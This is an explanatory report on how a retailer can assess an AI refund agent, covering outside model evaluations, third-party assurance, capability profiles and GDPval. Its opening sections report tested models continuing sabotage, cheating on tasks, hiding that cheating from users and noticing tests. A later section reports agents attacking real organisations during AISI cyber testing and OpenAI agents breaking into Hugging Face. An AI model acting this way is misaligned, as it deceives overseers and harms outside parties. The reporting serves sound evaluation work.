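The system card also summarises tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging research on AI safety. When AISI placed Sol in the middle of sabotage that had already begun, Sol actively continued it in about 1% of cases, the same share as GPT-5.5, and usually didn't tell the user. In AISI's cyber tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, whereas METR had caught Sol cheating more than any other public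 model on its harness. Both findings can be right, since the tasks and harnesses differed, but a buyer who had hired only one of the two organisations would have formed an opinion of the model that depended on which one it chose.

OpenAI and AISI also differed on how easily a supervisor can catch Sol misbehaving. OpenAI averaged its tests and found that Sol's chain of thought was about as revealing as GPT-5.5's. AISI found Sol easier to monitor than older models for someone who can read its reasoning, but harder for someone who sees only its actions and messages. Given tasks with impossible targets, Sol often played down its cheating in messages to the user or didn't mention it, while calling it cheating in its reasoning. AISI had less access to the older models' reasoning, so the comparison between models is uncertain. AISI's finding is still more useful to the retailer, whose staff will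 probably see the agent's note on a customer's file but not the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 16% of samples Sol remarked that its conduct was being tested, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may notice tests less often or only mention them less often. METR has a similar worry about future models. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared Sol's misconduct, but says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

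METR discloses limits on its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions and no wording that affected the tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on private information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

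An outside assessment may also be published after a company has chosen a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. Six days after the release, it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A company that chose Astra in its first week did not have AISI's September 28 report, which said that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

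None of these documents compares the developer's and the outside specialists' conclusions with how the model behaved after deployment, so they can't show who judges more accurately. They show only that the outside specialists asked different questions and sometimes got less reassuring answers.

### Working arrangements

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions that outsiders serve for developers, and "tested by outside experts" in a vendor's brochure could refer to any of them.

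| Function | What the outsiders do | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeat the developer's tests, or review its methods and reasoning | Rerun the vendor's cases and check whether any of them involve requests above $200 |
| Robustness | Apply their own methods, including deliberate attacks on safeguards | Write new cases and pose as a dishonest customer |
| Supplementation | Lend the developer skills or staff for its own tests | Help the vendor write realistic cases, using experience from another refund desk |

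Confirmation can expose scoring errors and conclusions that the data don't support, but it mostly keeps the developer's choice of questions. Robustness work takes more time and usually more hands-on access. Supplementation may greatly improve the vendor's tests without giving the retailer an independent opinion. The Forum, which represents the companies being assessed, also recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information they need. That protects trade secrets, but an assessor may not know what to ask for until they have seen more than the minimum.

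Contracted testers such as METR usually work from outside, on a model that the developer makes available for a limited time. Government institutes have no product to sell and can compare companies. AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 with progressively harder tests. This let it conclude in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was a step up from earlier leading models. Such an institute won't test a retailer's refund agent, but its reports can help the retailer choose an underlying model.

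Evaluators embedded in the company, with nearly the same access as its staff, could examine things a contracted tester can't. METR's guidance on assessing loss of control includes analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. Both require records that developers rarely share outside the company. But an evaluator who works beside the developers for months may come to see the product as they do. For the retailer, a smaller version of this would be for the assessor to spend a few days at the vendor's office reading incident logs from other shops, with the customers' names removed.

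### A framework for third-party assurance

All the outside tests above concern models, while the retailer is buying a system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure that outsiders can use to assess a system built for one organisation. They take the term assurance from accounting. An audit, as they use the term, checks results after the fact and looks for violations. Assurance also examines the development process, begins while that process is under way and is meant to improve the system.

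The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from leaders and developers to end-users and the communities the system affects. A chart lists each person's responsibilities at each stage, from deciding what problem the system should solve to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews them with prepared questions and collects data, code and documents. A rubric describes four levels of practice on each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with one rating for the process and another for the outcome.

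Fixed rules turn these ratings into one of four overall grades, so the assessor doesn't have to form a general impression at the end, which is the step where Kuncel and colleagues found experts weakest. One grade means that the assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation. If the refund vendor withheld its error logs, the retailer would see this in the grade. The rubric gives every topic equal weight, but the manager of the refund desk would surely count a leak of customer records more heavily than poor documentation.

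Two of the researchers tried the procedure on a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The tagging tool existed partly because the firm was eager to show it was doing something with AI. Its designers had not properly consulted the people who would use it, and it never went into use. Staff at the housing agency wanted to know how their tool affected people in need of housing, but had no way to find out. Testing the software alone would not have revealed either problem, and asking about a tool's purpose early takes little effort.

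Six experts in AI assurance or governance gave their opinions of the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it sound and expected it to be usable. But a lawyer at a large car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, because internal teams often know the business and the system better. One expert thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and several wanted changes for companies that build on another firm's model, as the refund vendor does.

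Kim and colleagues call this evidence exploratory, and it is thin. They did not collect the system's data, performance results or documentation in either trial, so they tested the interviews but barely tested the assessment of outcomes. They used the first case to help design the rubric, so it is a poor test of the rubric. They also did not compare the framework with an organisation's usual practice or follow either organisation to see whether it improved. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services. The framework gives the retailer a good list of questions, but nobody has yet shown that systems with high grades perform better.

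### Rules on independent audit

Kim and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to get data on a system's outcomes unless the law requires the owner to provide it. Some rules call for independent checks. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a suitable evaluator.

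The New York law covers hiring and promotion, and the European code covers the makers of the most capable models, so neither applies to a refund desk. The retailer's assessor will probably see only what the vendor agrees in writing to show.

### Outside tests that reached real organisations

Outside specialists also make mistakes, and some of those mistakes affect people who had no part in the test. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off because it wants to know what they could do if misused.

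Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents acted against outsiders in 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, which used several models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. AISI admitted that its design choices and configuration had partly enabled the behaviour, and said that the agents' initiative had surprised it. OpenAI's system card, published on July 9, mentions a smaller, earlier warning, when Sol ran code on an external service during an impossible task and set off a security alert at AISI.

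Developers have had similar accidents. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. So the AISI case is a poor argument for leaving all testing to developers. As with the manager's 200 requests, though, a small test could easily have missed the problem. If the problem occurred at the same rate, ten runs would have had a 43% chance of showing nothing wrong.

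A refund agent has far fewer ways to do harm than the agents in AISI's test, but a careless assessor could still cause it to pay out real money or write to real customers. The assessor should therefore use invented customers and a copy of the payment tool that gives the usual replies without moving money. Messages should go only to an inbox the assessor controls, and no password in the test environment should work anywhere else. Before the first run, an engineer should confirm that the agent cannot reach the live systems. Someone outside the testing team should watch the outgoing traffic and have the authority to stop the test, because the security staff discovered the problem at AISI. On October 1, AISI published an account of how it had tightened the security of its evaluations and what work remained.

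The contract should say who may approve a connection to a live system, who informs the people affected if something goes wrong, and who pays for the damage. It should also settle what METR had to leave to an informal understanding. The vendor may correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but the assessor sends the conclusions to the retailer even if the vendor objects, along with a list of any access the vendor refused. The retailer, not the vendor, should pay the fee, and it should be the same whether the agent passes or fails.

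## Describing the role and matching a system to it

Before testing the system, the assessor needs an exact description of the job. The vendor's brochure is too general because it describes a product for many shops. The retailer's old advertisement for refund clerks is closer, but it leaves out what an employer can take for granted in any adult applicant, some of which an AI system may lack.

### Analysing the role

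A role analysis can begin with five lists. The assessor fills them in from request logs, software settings and staff rotas, and the manager corrects them.

| List | What to record | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each kind of request, how often it arrives and the hardest recent example | Plain returns, damaged goods, mixed payments, disputes |
| Permissions | Everything the system is able to do, including what its instructions forbid | Pay refunds, open customer records, write to customers |
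| Users | Everyone who deals with the system or reads its output | Honest and dishonest customers, and the finance staff who read its notes |
| Supervision | Who takes over, at what hours and with what information | Staff handle refunds above $200 and see the agent's note on the file |
| Costliest errors | Each serious mistake, with its likely frequency and cost | Paying twice, giving out someone's address |

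The task list should include the number of requests for each task, because people tend to describe a job by its most common task. Suppose 10,000 requests a month consist of 7,400 plain returns, 1,800 claims for damaged goods, 600 orders that combine discount codes, gift cards or partial returns, and 200 disputes about an earlier refusal. An agent that got half of the 600 mixed orders wrong and everything else right would be correct 97% of the time, but it would make 300 wrong refunds a month, all in a task that the manager might not have thought to mention.

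The error list should give the frequency and cost of each error. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. If it miscalculates one refund in 50 by $5, the retailer loses $1,000 a month. If it sends a customer's address to a stranger once in 10,000 requests, and each case costs $5,000 in compensation and staff time, the retailer loses $5,000 a month. The disclosure is 200 times rarer but costs five times as much per month, so the assessor should plan more tests for it than its frequency alone would justify.

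The assessor then asks people who do the work what it requires. For the 1991 edition of the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, trained analysts visited workplaces to interview and watch workers. The retailer's assessor can do the same on a small scale by sitting beside two or three clerks and asking, after each request, what they checked and why. Watching is important because people rarely mention what they do automatically. A clerk may glance at the date of an earlier refund on every file but never list this as a step.

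It is best to question the clerks separately and compare their answers. *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* (2003) points out that a description of what a job requires can't be valid unless the experts it is based on agree. But clerks who agree may still all have overlooked the same thing.

### Lists of abilities made for people

An assessor who has never run a refund desk can look up similar work in O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a free US Department of Labor database. It describes occupations, which are broader than jobs. The National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010) gives the example of commercial pilots, whose jobs vary by employer and aircraft. The database therefore won't list the $200 limit, but the assessor can use its entry for customer service work to check for tasks the manager may have forgotten.

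By August, the O*NET database held information from job holders and occupational experts on 912 occupations, according to *What's New?* (2026). A technical report from September expands the list of working conditions from 57 to 81, with additions including remote work and electronic monitoring of performance.

O*NET's list of 52 abilities comes from the work of psychologist Edwin Fleishman, who classified tasks by the human abilities they require. For each occupation, eight trained O*NET analysts rate every ability's importance, which is how much the work depends on it, and its level, which is how much of it the work requires. At a refund desk, reading comprehension may be very important but needed only at a modest level, because customers' emails are seldom hard to understand.

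The analysts' ratings are very consistent, with O*NET reporting reliability between 0.98 and 1.00 for chief executives, general managers and purchasing managers. The breadth of the list makes agreement easier, since it's obvious that a chief executive needs to speak well and doesn't need to lift much. Handel, a sociologist who reviewed the database, was impressed by its scope and sampling but found its questions and answer options often vague or overly complex.

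O*NET's list of 52 abilities includes many that an AI system may not need and leaves out some that it does. It classes 21 as cognitive, 9 as physical, 10 as psychomotor (controlling objects with the body) and 12 as sensory. Most of the 31 non-cognitive abilities are irrelevant to an agent that reads and writes text. More seriously, lists made for people leave out some mental abilities because applicants can be assumed to have them. One is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, which people acquire as babies. An AI system that lost track of a parcel in the post might refund it twice, and an assessor using a list made for people would have had no reason to test for that.

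### A shared scale for work and AI systems

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) measure what AI systems can do and ask employees what their work needs, using the same set of capabilities for both. Employees are bad at predicting how an AI system will perform, but this method only requires them to describe their own work. When a developer releases a new model, the researchers can measure it without repeating the survey, because the work changes more slowly than the models.

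The list has 18 capabilities, drawn from research on human thinking. It covers memory, control of one's own thinking, objects and space (including object permanence), dealing with other people, and a few general abilities such as reasoning about causes.

For each capability, a written guide defines six levels of demand, from 0 (the task doesn't need it) to 5 (the task needs a very high level). In the guide for theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want), solving a sudoku alone is level 0, and inferring that a child is crying because she dropped her ice cream is level 1. The researchers had in mind that most adults could meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand, but they don't claim the levels match fixed shares of the population. A level 4 demand on memory is also not equal to a level 4 demand on theory of mind.

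Prunty and colleagues then needed test questions with known demands. They borrowed the method of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), in which a language model reads each question in an existing benchmark and rates its demands using a written guide. That project used its own 18 scales to rate 16,108 questions, drawn from 20 benchmarks according to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues. People independently checked the ratings.

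For the new study, two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rated questions from 22 benchmarks. The researchers removed 41 questions with invalid ratings, leaving 19,535. They compared the two models' ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the questions in the same order of difficulty and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Agreement was highest for theory of mind (0.81). It was close to zero for attention and inhibitory control (0.09) and for prospective memory (−0.03), so the researchers dropped both capabilities. The lowest correlation among the 16 capabilities they kept was 0.38.

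Agreement within one level is limited evidence that a scale is reliable, because most questions sit at low levels and two raters can easily land close together by chance. The researchers point out that even for the weaker scales, the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions, but the figure was 79% and 82% for the two capabilities they dropped. Working memory and mental simulation, with correlations just under 0.40, are therefore shaky scales, but the final profiles include both.

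The dropped capabilities would also matter at a refund desk. Prospective memory is remembering to do what one had planned, such as writing back to a customer once the courier replies. Inhibitory control includes keeping to the task when something else competes for attention, such as when a customer changes the subject to an old grievance. The retailer's assessor would have to test both another way.

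Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the systems tested in the study. Prunty and colleagues argue that rating a question with a guide written by people is a different task from answering it, and they cite earlier research in which AI raters agreed well with human experts. Nothing in their results suggests that Gemini 3 Flash benefited from having both roles, but a few hundred human ratings would have been a stronger check than a second model.

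### From test results to a profile

Difficult questions tend to demand several capabilities at once, so when a system fails, it is hard to tell which one it lacked. The researchers therefore merged capabilities whose demands rose and fell together, leaving eight. The table gives the average result for the six systems they tested, on a logarithmic scale explained below.

| Merged capability | What it includes | At the refund desk | Average of six systems |
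|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | Remembering facts | Knowing the usual rules on returns | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, empathy | Telling a confused customer from a dishonest one | 4.08 |
| Language | Communicating information | Explaining a refusal clearly | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | Working memory, switching between tasks, judging one's own performance, spotting patterns | Keeping the order, the discount and an earlier refund in view together | 3.70 |
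| Episodic memory | Remembering earlier events | Recalling what the customer wrote three messages ago | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, learned procedures, imagining outcomes, spatial reasoning | Checking the return before calculating and paying | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | Cause and effect, seeing what something can be used for | Realising that a courier's photo can settle whether a parcel arrived | 1.22 |
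| Object permanence | Knowing that unseen things still exist and have effects | Treating a parcel in the post as still on its way | 0.29 |

The method rests on a simple subtraction. For each capability that a question demands, the researchers take the system's capability, c, and subtract the demand level, D:

margin = c − D.

A positive margin means the system has more of the capability than the question needs. Capabilities with a demand of 0 don't enter the calculation. Because c is a natural logarithm, each extra level of demand makes a question about 2.7 times as difficult.

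The margins then have to become a single chance of success. One way is to average them, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. The researchers instead use a formula that leans towards the smallest margin:

z = α − log(average of e^(−margin)),

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The constant α sets the general difficulty of the test and is the same for every system. Suppose a question about a mixed refund requires language at level 2 and planning at level 3, and a system has language at level 4 and planning at level 2, so its margins are 2 and −1. With α at 0, averaging the margins would give the system a 62% chance of success. The researchers' formula gives 41%, because fluent language helps only a little when the plan is wrong.

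The researchers infer a system's profile by finding the capabilities that would best explain which questions it passed and failed. They express each result as a range of plausible values, which is wider where the test contains little evidence. No question in the battery reaches level 5 on any merged capability and few reach level 4, so the test provides little evidence about the hardest work.

Prunty and colleagues tested three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three older or smaller OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini). Their profiles had similar shapes, with high values for facts, language and social understanding and low values for planning and for reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro's value for planning was 4.25, well above the next best system's 2.37. The systems differed less in knowledge and language, so the strongest were ahead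 mainly because of planning and control.

The raw scores differ much less between capabilities than the profiles do. The systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that demand semantic memory and 57.3% of those that demand action planning, yet the profiles rate the two capabilities at 5.59 and 1.99. Nearly every question demands both, so the gap in the profiles comes from interpreting the pattern of failures across questions under the model's assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, the profiles could be badly wrong too.

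### Asking employees what their work needs

The other half of the method is a questionnaire that takes about 30 minutes. Employees chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, which the researchers adapted from the occupational database. The employees read an explanation of each capability and took a short quiz. For each chosen activity, they then equipped an imaginary "robot helper" by picking the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them. Capabilities they didn't pick counted as zero.

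In total, 410 of the 539 respondents passed the quality checks, including 85 from participating companies and 325 from an online panel. They worked in six fields, from warehousing to client care. The two groups weighted most activities similarly, with an average correlation of 0.80, but the correlation was 0.23 for coding, which only about 20 people had rated.

Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and knowledge of procedures received the most points for nearly every activity. Other abilities mattered for particular activities, such as social understanding for building rapport with customers.

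Employees seldom chose object permanence, which the researchers had added to the list because lists made for people leave it out. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people overlook such abilities because they use them without noticing, and the limit of five choices makes this worse. Object permanence was the systems' weakest capability on average, but the employees' choices gave it almost no weight. If a capability counts for 2% of the total, a fall from 3.5 to 0.3 lowers the suitability score described below by only 0.06.

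The retailer's assessor can partly correct for this with the list of most costly errors. The assessor asks a clerk what would make a new colleague refund the same parcel twice, rather than which abilities matter. A likely answer is forgetting that the first refund is still going through the bank, which identifies object permanence as a capability the role needs. The assessor can then weight that capability properly or, better, write a test case for it.

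### The suitability score

The score combines a system's profile with the importance of each capability for an activity. Prunty and colleagues use a weighted power mean, a kind of average with an adjustable rule for how strengths and weaknesses combine:

S = (Σ w · θ^p)^(1/p).

- S is the suitability of one system for one activity.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the capabilities.
- w is the weight of a capability, its share of the points that employees gave. The weights add up to 1.
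- θ is the system's level of that capability on an ordinary scale. It equals e^c, where c is the log-capability in the profile.
- p sets how far a high capability can make up for a low one.

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which the researchers use. The geometric mean is easy to calculate because log S is the weighted average of the log-capabilities. Lower values of p give the weakest capability more influence, and in the extreme case it alone determines S.

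Suppose the clerks' answers give language a weight of 0.5, planning 0.3 and social understanding 0.2. System A has log-capabilities of 4, 2 and 4, so it writes well and understands people but plans poorly. System B has 3.5 for all three. The geometric mean for A is

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.4,

and for B it is 3.5, so B is the better match. For the arithmetic mean, the log-capabilities first go back to the ordinary scale, where e^4 is 54.6, e^2 is 7.4 and e^3.5 is 33.1. A now scores

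0.5 × 54.6 + 0.3 × 7.4 + 0.2 × 54.6 = 40.4,

whose logarithm is 3.70. B stays at 3.50, so A comes out ahead.

| Rule | p | System A (log S) | System B (log S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 3.40 | 3.50 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 2.93 | 3.50 |
| Weakest capability only | −∞ | 2.00 | 3.50 |

The two systems tie when p is about 0.26. The retailer can't determine by testing which side of that value to choose, because p reflects a judgement about whether, in this work, being very good at one thing makes up for being poor at another. For mixed refunds it hardly does. A well-written email doesn't make up for a refund sent to the wrong card, so the retailer should use the geometric mean or something stricter. For an agent that only drafts replies for a clerk to check, the arithmetic mean may be reasonable, because the clerk does the planning. The manager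 should set p, like the weights, before anyone sees the scores.

Prunty and colleagues varied p from −2 to 2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in first place throughout for 17 of the 18 activities. The exception was administrative work, where it lost first place at p = 2. The lower rankings were less firm. On average, fewer than six of the 15 pairs of systems per activity kept the same order throughout and also had ranges that did not overlap.

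The ranking also hardly varied between activities, because nearly all of them draw on the same core capabilities. A buyer who knew which of these six systems was strongest overall would therefore have learned little more from the survey of employees. The survey was more informative for social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o-mini moved up to first among the four weaker systems.

### How far the researchers tested the method

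Nobody knows a real system's true capabilities, so Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated agents whose capabilities they had set themselves. They generated each agent's answers to the test questions and checked whether the method could recover the original profile. The correlation between true and estimated values was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the capability. The agents' ranking by suitability score was also close to the true ranking, with a correlation of 0.91.

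These results depended on using the same constant α for every system. When the researchers estimated α separately for each agent, the method recovered the shape of a profile equally well, but the correlation for an agent's overall level fell from 0.98 to 0.12. A capable agent on a hard test and a weak agent on an easy test can produce the same answers, so the method needs a common reference point. As a result, each system's level is relative to the others in the analysis. If the retailer adds a seventh system, the assessor has to recalculate all seven together and can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

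The researchers used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to analyse them. They acknowledge that the test shows only that the method can recover profiles if its assumptions are true. It is still unknown whether real AI systems fail in the way the formula describes, with the weakest capability dragging down the rest.

The simulated agents also had less uneven capabilities than the real systems. Their log-capabilities ranged from 1.08 to 4.60, but 18 of the 48 estimates for the six real systems lie outside that range, including most of those for semantic memory and object permanence. The simulation therefore offers no direct evidence on how accurately the method measures extreme strengths and weaknesses, which a buyer most needs to know about.

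Even a perfect profile would not show whether a system is good enough. Employees rated only how important each capability is, while the government analysts also rate how much of it the work demands. A score of 3.5 therefore doesn't correspond to any rate of correct refunds. Prunty and colleagues describe the score as a way to choose promising candidates for a pilot, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to shortlist applicants for a probationary period. They suggest rating the demands of workplace tasks with the same guides as the test questions, which would put the work and the systems on one scale. The retailer could try this with a few dozen old requests.

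The researchers tested models in isolation, mostly with written questions, so a model's profile may understate what the refund agent can do with its tools. For example, a payment tool that lists every pending refund supplies some of the object permanence that the model lacks. The agent may also do the job differently from a person. A clerk has to remember the order and the discount, but the agent may have the whole record available at every step. Employees' weights describe how people do the work, and the researchers say that only results from actual deployments can show where those weights mislead.

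### Matching duty by duty

The questionnaire covers broad activities such as "communicating", but a refund clerk has specific duties. Prunty and colleagues therefore also interviewed experienced employees, who rated all 18 capabilities for their role as a whole and again for three of its main duties. For a senior customer service employee at a firm identified only as Company X, these duties were informing customers about their rights, helping them with applications and documenting the conversations.

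This is the part of the study closest to the retailer's problem. The clerks could rate explaining the policy, working out a mixed refund and writing the note on the file as separate duties. Explaining the policy relies on language and factual knowledge, in which all six systems in the study were relatively strong, while working out a mixed refund needs much more planning. The retailer might then let the agent explain the policy and leave mixed refunds to staff, which is a more useful result than one score for the whole role. One clerk's ratings are only one opinion, so the assessor should interview at least two clerks and look into any duty they rate very differently.

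The researchers also used 35 questionnaires from Company X to map its activities by importance and by how well the six systems suited them. Communicating and researching appeared as the best opportunities, while problem solving was important but less well suited. The dividing lines on the map are medians, so about half of the activities will always count as well suited, even if every system is poor at all of them. The map therefore does not show which activities AI can already do.

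The retailer can reasonably use all this to cut a list of six possible systems to two or three, and to decide which duties to try them on. The assessor should give the shortlisted systems the retailer's own tools and real refund requests, starting with the 600 mixed orders, because the systems in the study differed most in planning.

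## Work samples graded by practitioners

The retailer now has a shortlist of two or three systems, and the most direct way to choose between them is to give each one some of the real work. Work samples predict people's job performance only moderately well, but they suit an AI agent well because it can attempt a hundred old requests in an afternoon. People who know the job then mark the results.

### Building the sample

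It is safer to draw test cases at random from the request log and ask the clerks to add what the log lacks than to have one experienced clerk write them. People in the same job have different ideas of what is typical. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director might think mostly of activities and equipment rentals, while someone at a city community centre may spend much more time on schedules and paperwork. At the retailer, a clerk who handles shoes would write different cases from one who handles furniture.

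A random draw from the whole log can include too few of the less common requests. Mixed orders make up 600 of the 10,000 monthly requests, so a random sample of 120 would include about seven of them, and probably no attempt to obtain another customer's address. The assessor should therefore draw a set number from each kind of request and write extra cases for rare but serious errors.

A sample built this way has a larger share of hard cases than the real workload, so the assessor has to correct for this when forecasting. Suppose the agent gets 1 of 60 plain returns and 12 of 60 mixed orders wrong. The raw error rate is 10.8%, but in the real workload plain returns are about twelve times as common as mixed orders. Using the real monthly volumes, the assessor would forecast errors on about 123 plain returns and 120 mixed orders, or 3.0% of those 8,000 requests.

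The assessor sets the scoring rules before any system attempts the cases. A refund amount is either right or wrong, but the logged amount may be a clerk's mistake, so a senior clerk should recalculate it. Two good clerks may disagree about whether a torn seam is a manufacturing fault. For such judgements, the rules can list what any acceptable reply must do, such as quote the policy correctly and mention the customer's photo, and leave the decision itself to the graders.

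A score of 90% means little until the retailer knows how its clerks do on the same cases, so the graders should see human work alongside the agent's without knowing which is which. Clerks who grade the work may mark an agent down because it threatens their jobs, or up because it writes well. To hide who wrote each reply, the assessor can remove names and times and put every reply into the same template.

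### GDPval

OpenAI applied this design to a large part of office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The company introduced it in September 2025 and made 220 of the tasks public. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in each. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

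Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks based on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task has a request, often with files to consult, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one in which a touring band's sound technician must produce a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. Other experts reviewed each task, five times on average, to check that it was typical of the occupation and that a colleague could complete it from the material provided. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average.

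For the 220 public tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the models and the human expert. Each of seven models attempted each task three times, and three people graded every attempt, giving nine comparisons per model per task. A comparison took over an hour on average. Even without labels, some graders may have guessed the source, because OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

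Graders who judged the same piece agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Picking winners by coin toss would have produced 50% agreement. Professionals' opinions of a report evidently depend largely on taste. For a refund desk, graders should agree more about amounts than about tone.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy. The strongest models came close to human experts in government, retail and wholesale, and all models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours. These scores are out of date because developers have since replaced all seven models.

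OpenAI ran the study, paid the experts and chose the occupations, while outside practitioners did the grading. A rival's model won, which makes it less likely that the grading favoured OpenAI. Days after the release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, called the benchmark "extremely well put together" in *Import AI 429* (Clark, 2025). However, the models worked under different conditions, so a buyer should read the scores as comparisons of whole systems. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its ordinary user interface, to include a new feature for creating files, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

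### Why the human work won

Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files or use the data they were given. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. Every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

Some of these faults were easy to fix. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files had stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers told it to convert its pages to images and look at them before submitting. The same instructions reduced the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. A vendor that knows its model could make similar changes to the refund agent's instructions, so the retailer should test the agent after the vendor finishes configuring it.

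A win rate counts a dull report and a dangerous one as the same loss, so the researchers asked further experts to rate how serious GPT-5's losses were. Most often, the experts rated the work usable but weaker than the human's. In about 23% of ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% of ratings called the work bad or worse, including roughly 3% that called it catastrophic, meaning it would do real harm, for example by insulting a customer or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 won some of the time, catastrophic work can't have been more than about 2% of everything it produced. That 2% would barely change an average quality score, but a retailer with 10,000 requests a month would have to plan for it if its agent had a similar rate.

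Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a professional saves by trying a model first. The professional checks the model's work and does the task again if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) · H.

When a professional checks a model's work and redoes whatever fails, the model's own working time is usually tiny. Using the model therefore saves time only if the share of work that passes, its win rate, is greater than the checking time divided by the time the professional needs to do the task alone. Checking took 109 minutes on average and doing the task took 404, so the break-even win rate is 27%. The older GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%, so using it made the professional slower. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a person, but with a win rate of 39.0%, the professional finished only 1.12 times faster once checking and redoing were included.

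Suppose a clerk at the refund desk needs six minutes to handle a request and three to check the agent's handling of it. The retailer then saves time only if more than half of the agent's work passes. The GDPval calculation required work that beat an expert's, but the retailer might need only acceptable work. Neither calculation accounts for serious mistakes that the checker misses.

### Letting models do the grading

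Because human grading is slow, OpenAI also trained a model to imitate it. This grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, not far below the experts' 71% agreement with each other. But it was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, probably because it was based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour answers like their own. It also could not properly grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues do not regard it as a full substitute for experts.

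Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version, GDPval-AA. Models work on the 220 public tasks, other models judge the results in pairs, and the company converts the outcomes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In April 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI at work, asked people to stop reporting the scores. He wrote that letting Google's Gemini 3.1 judge answers to public questions "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026).

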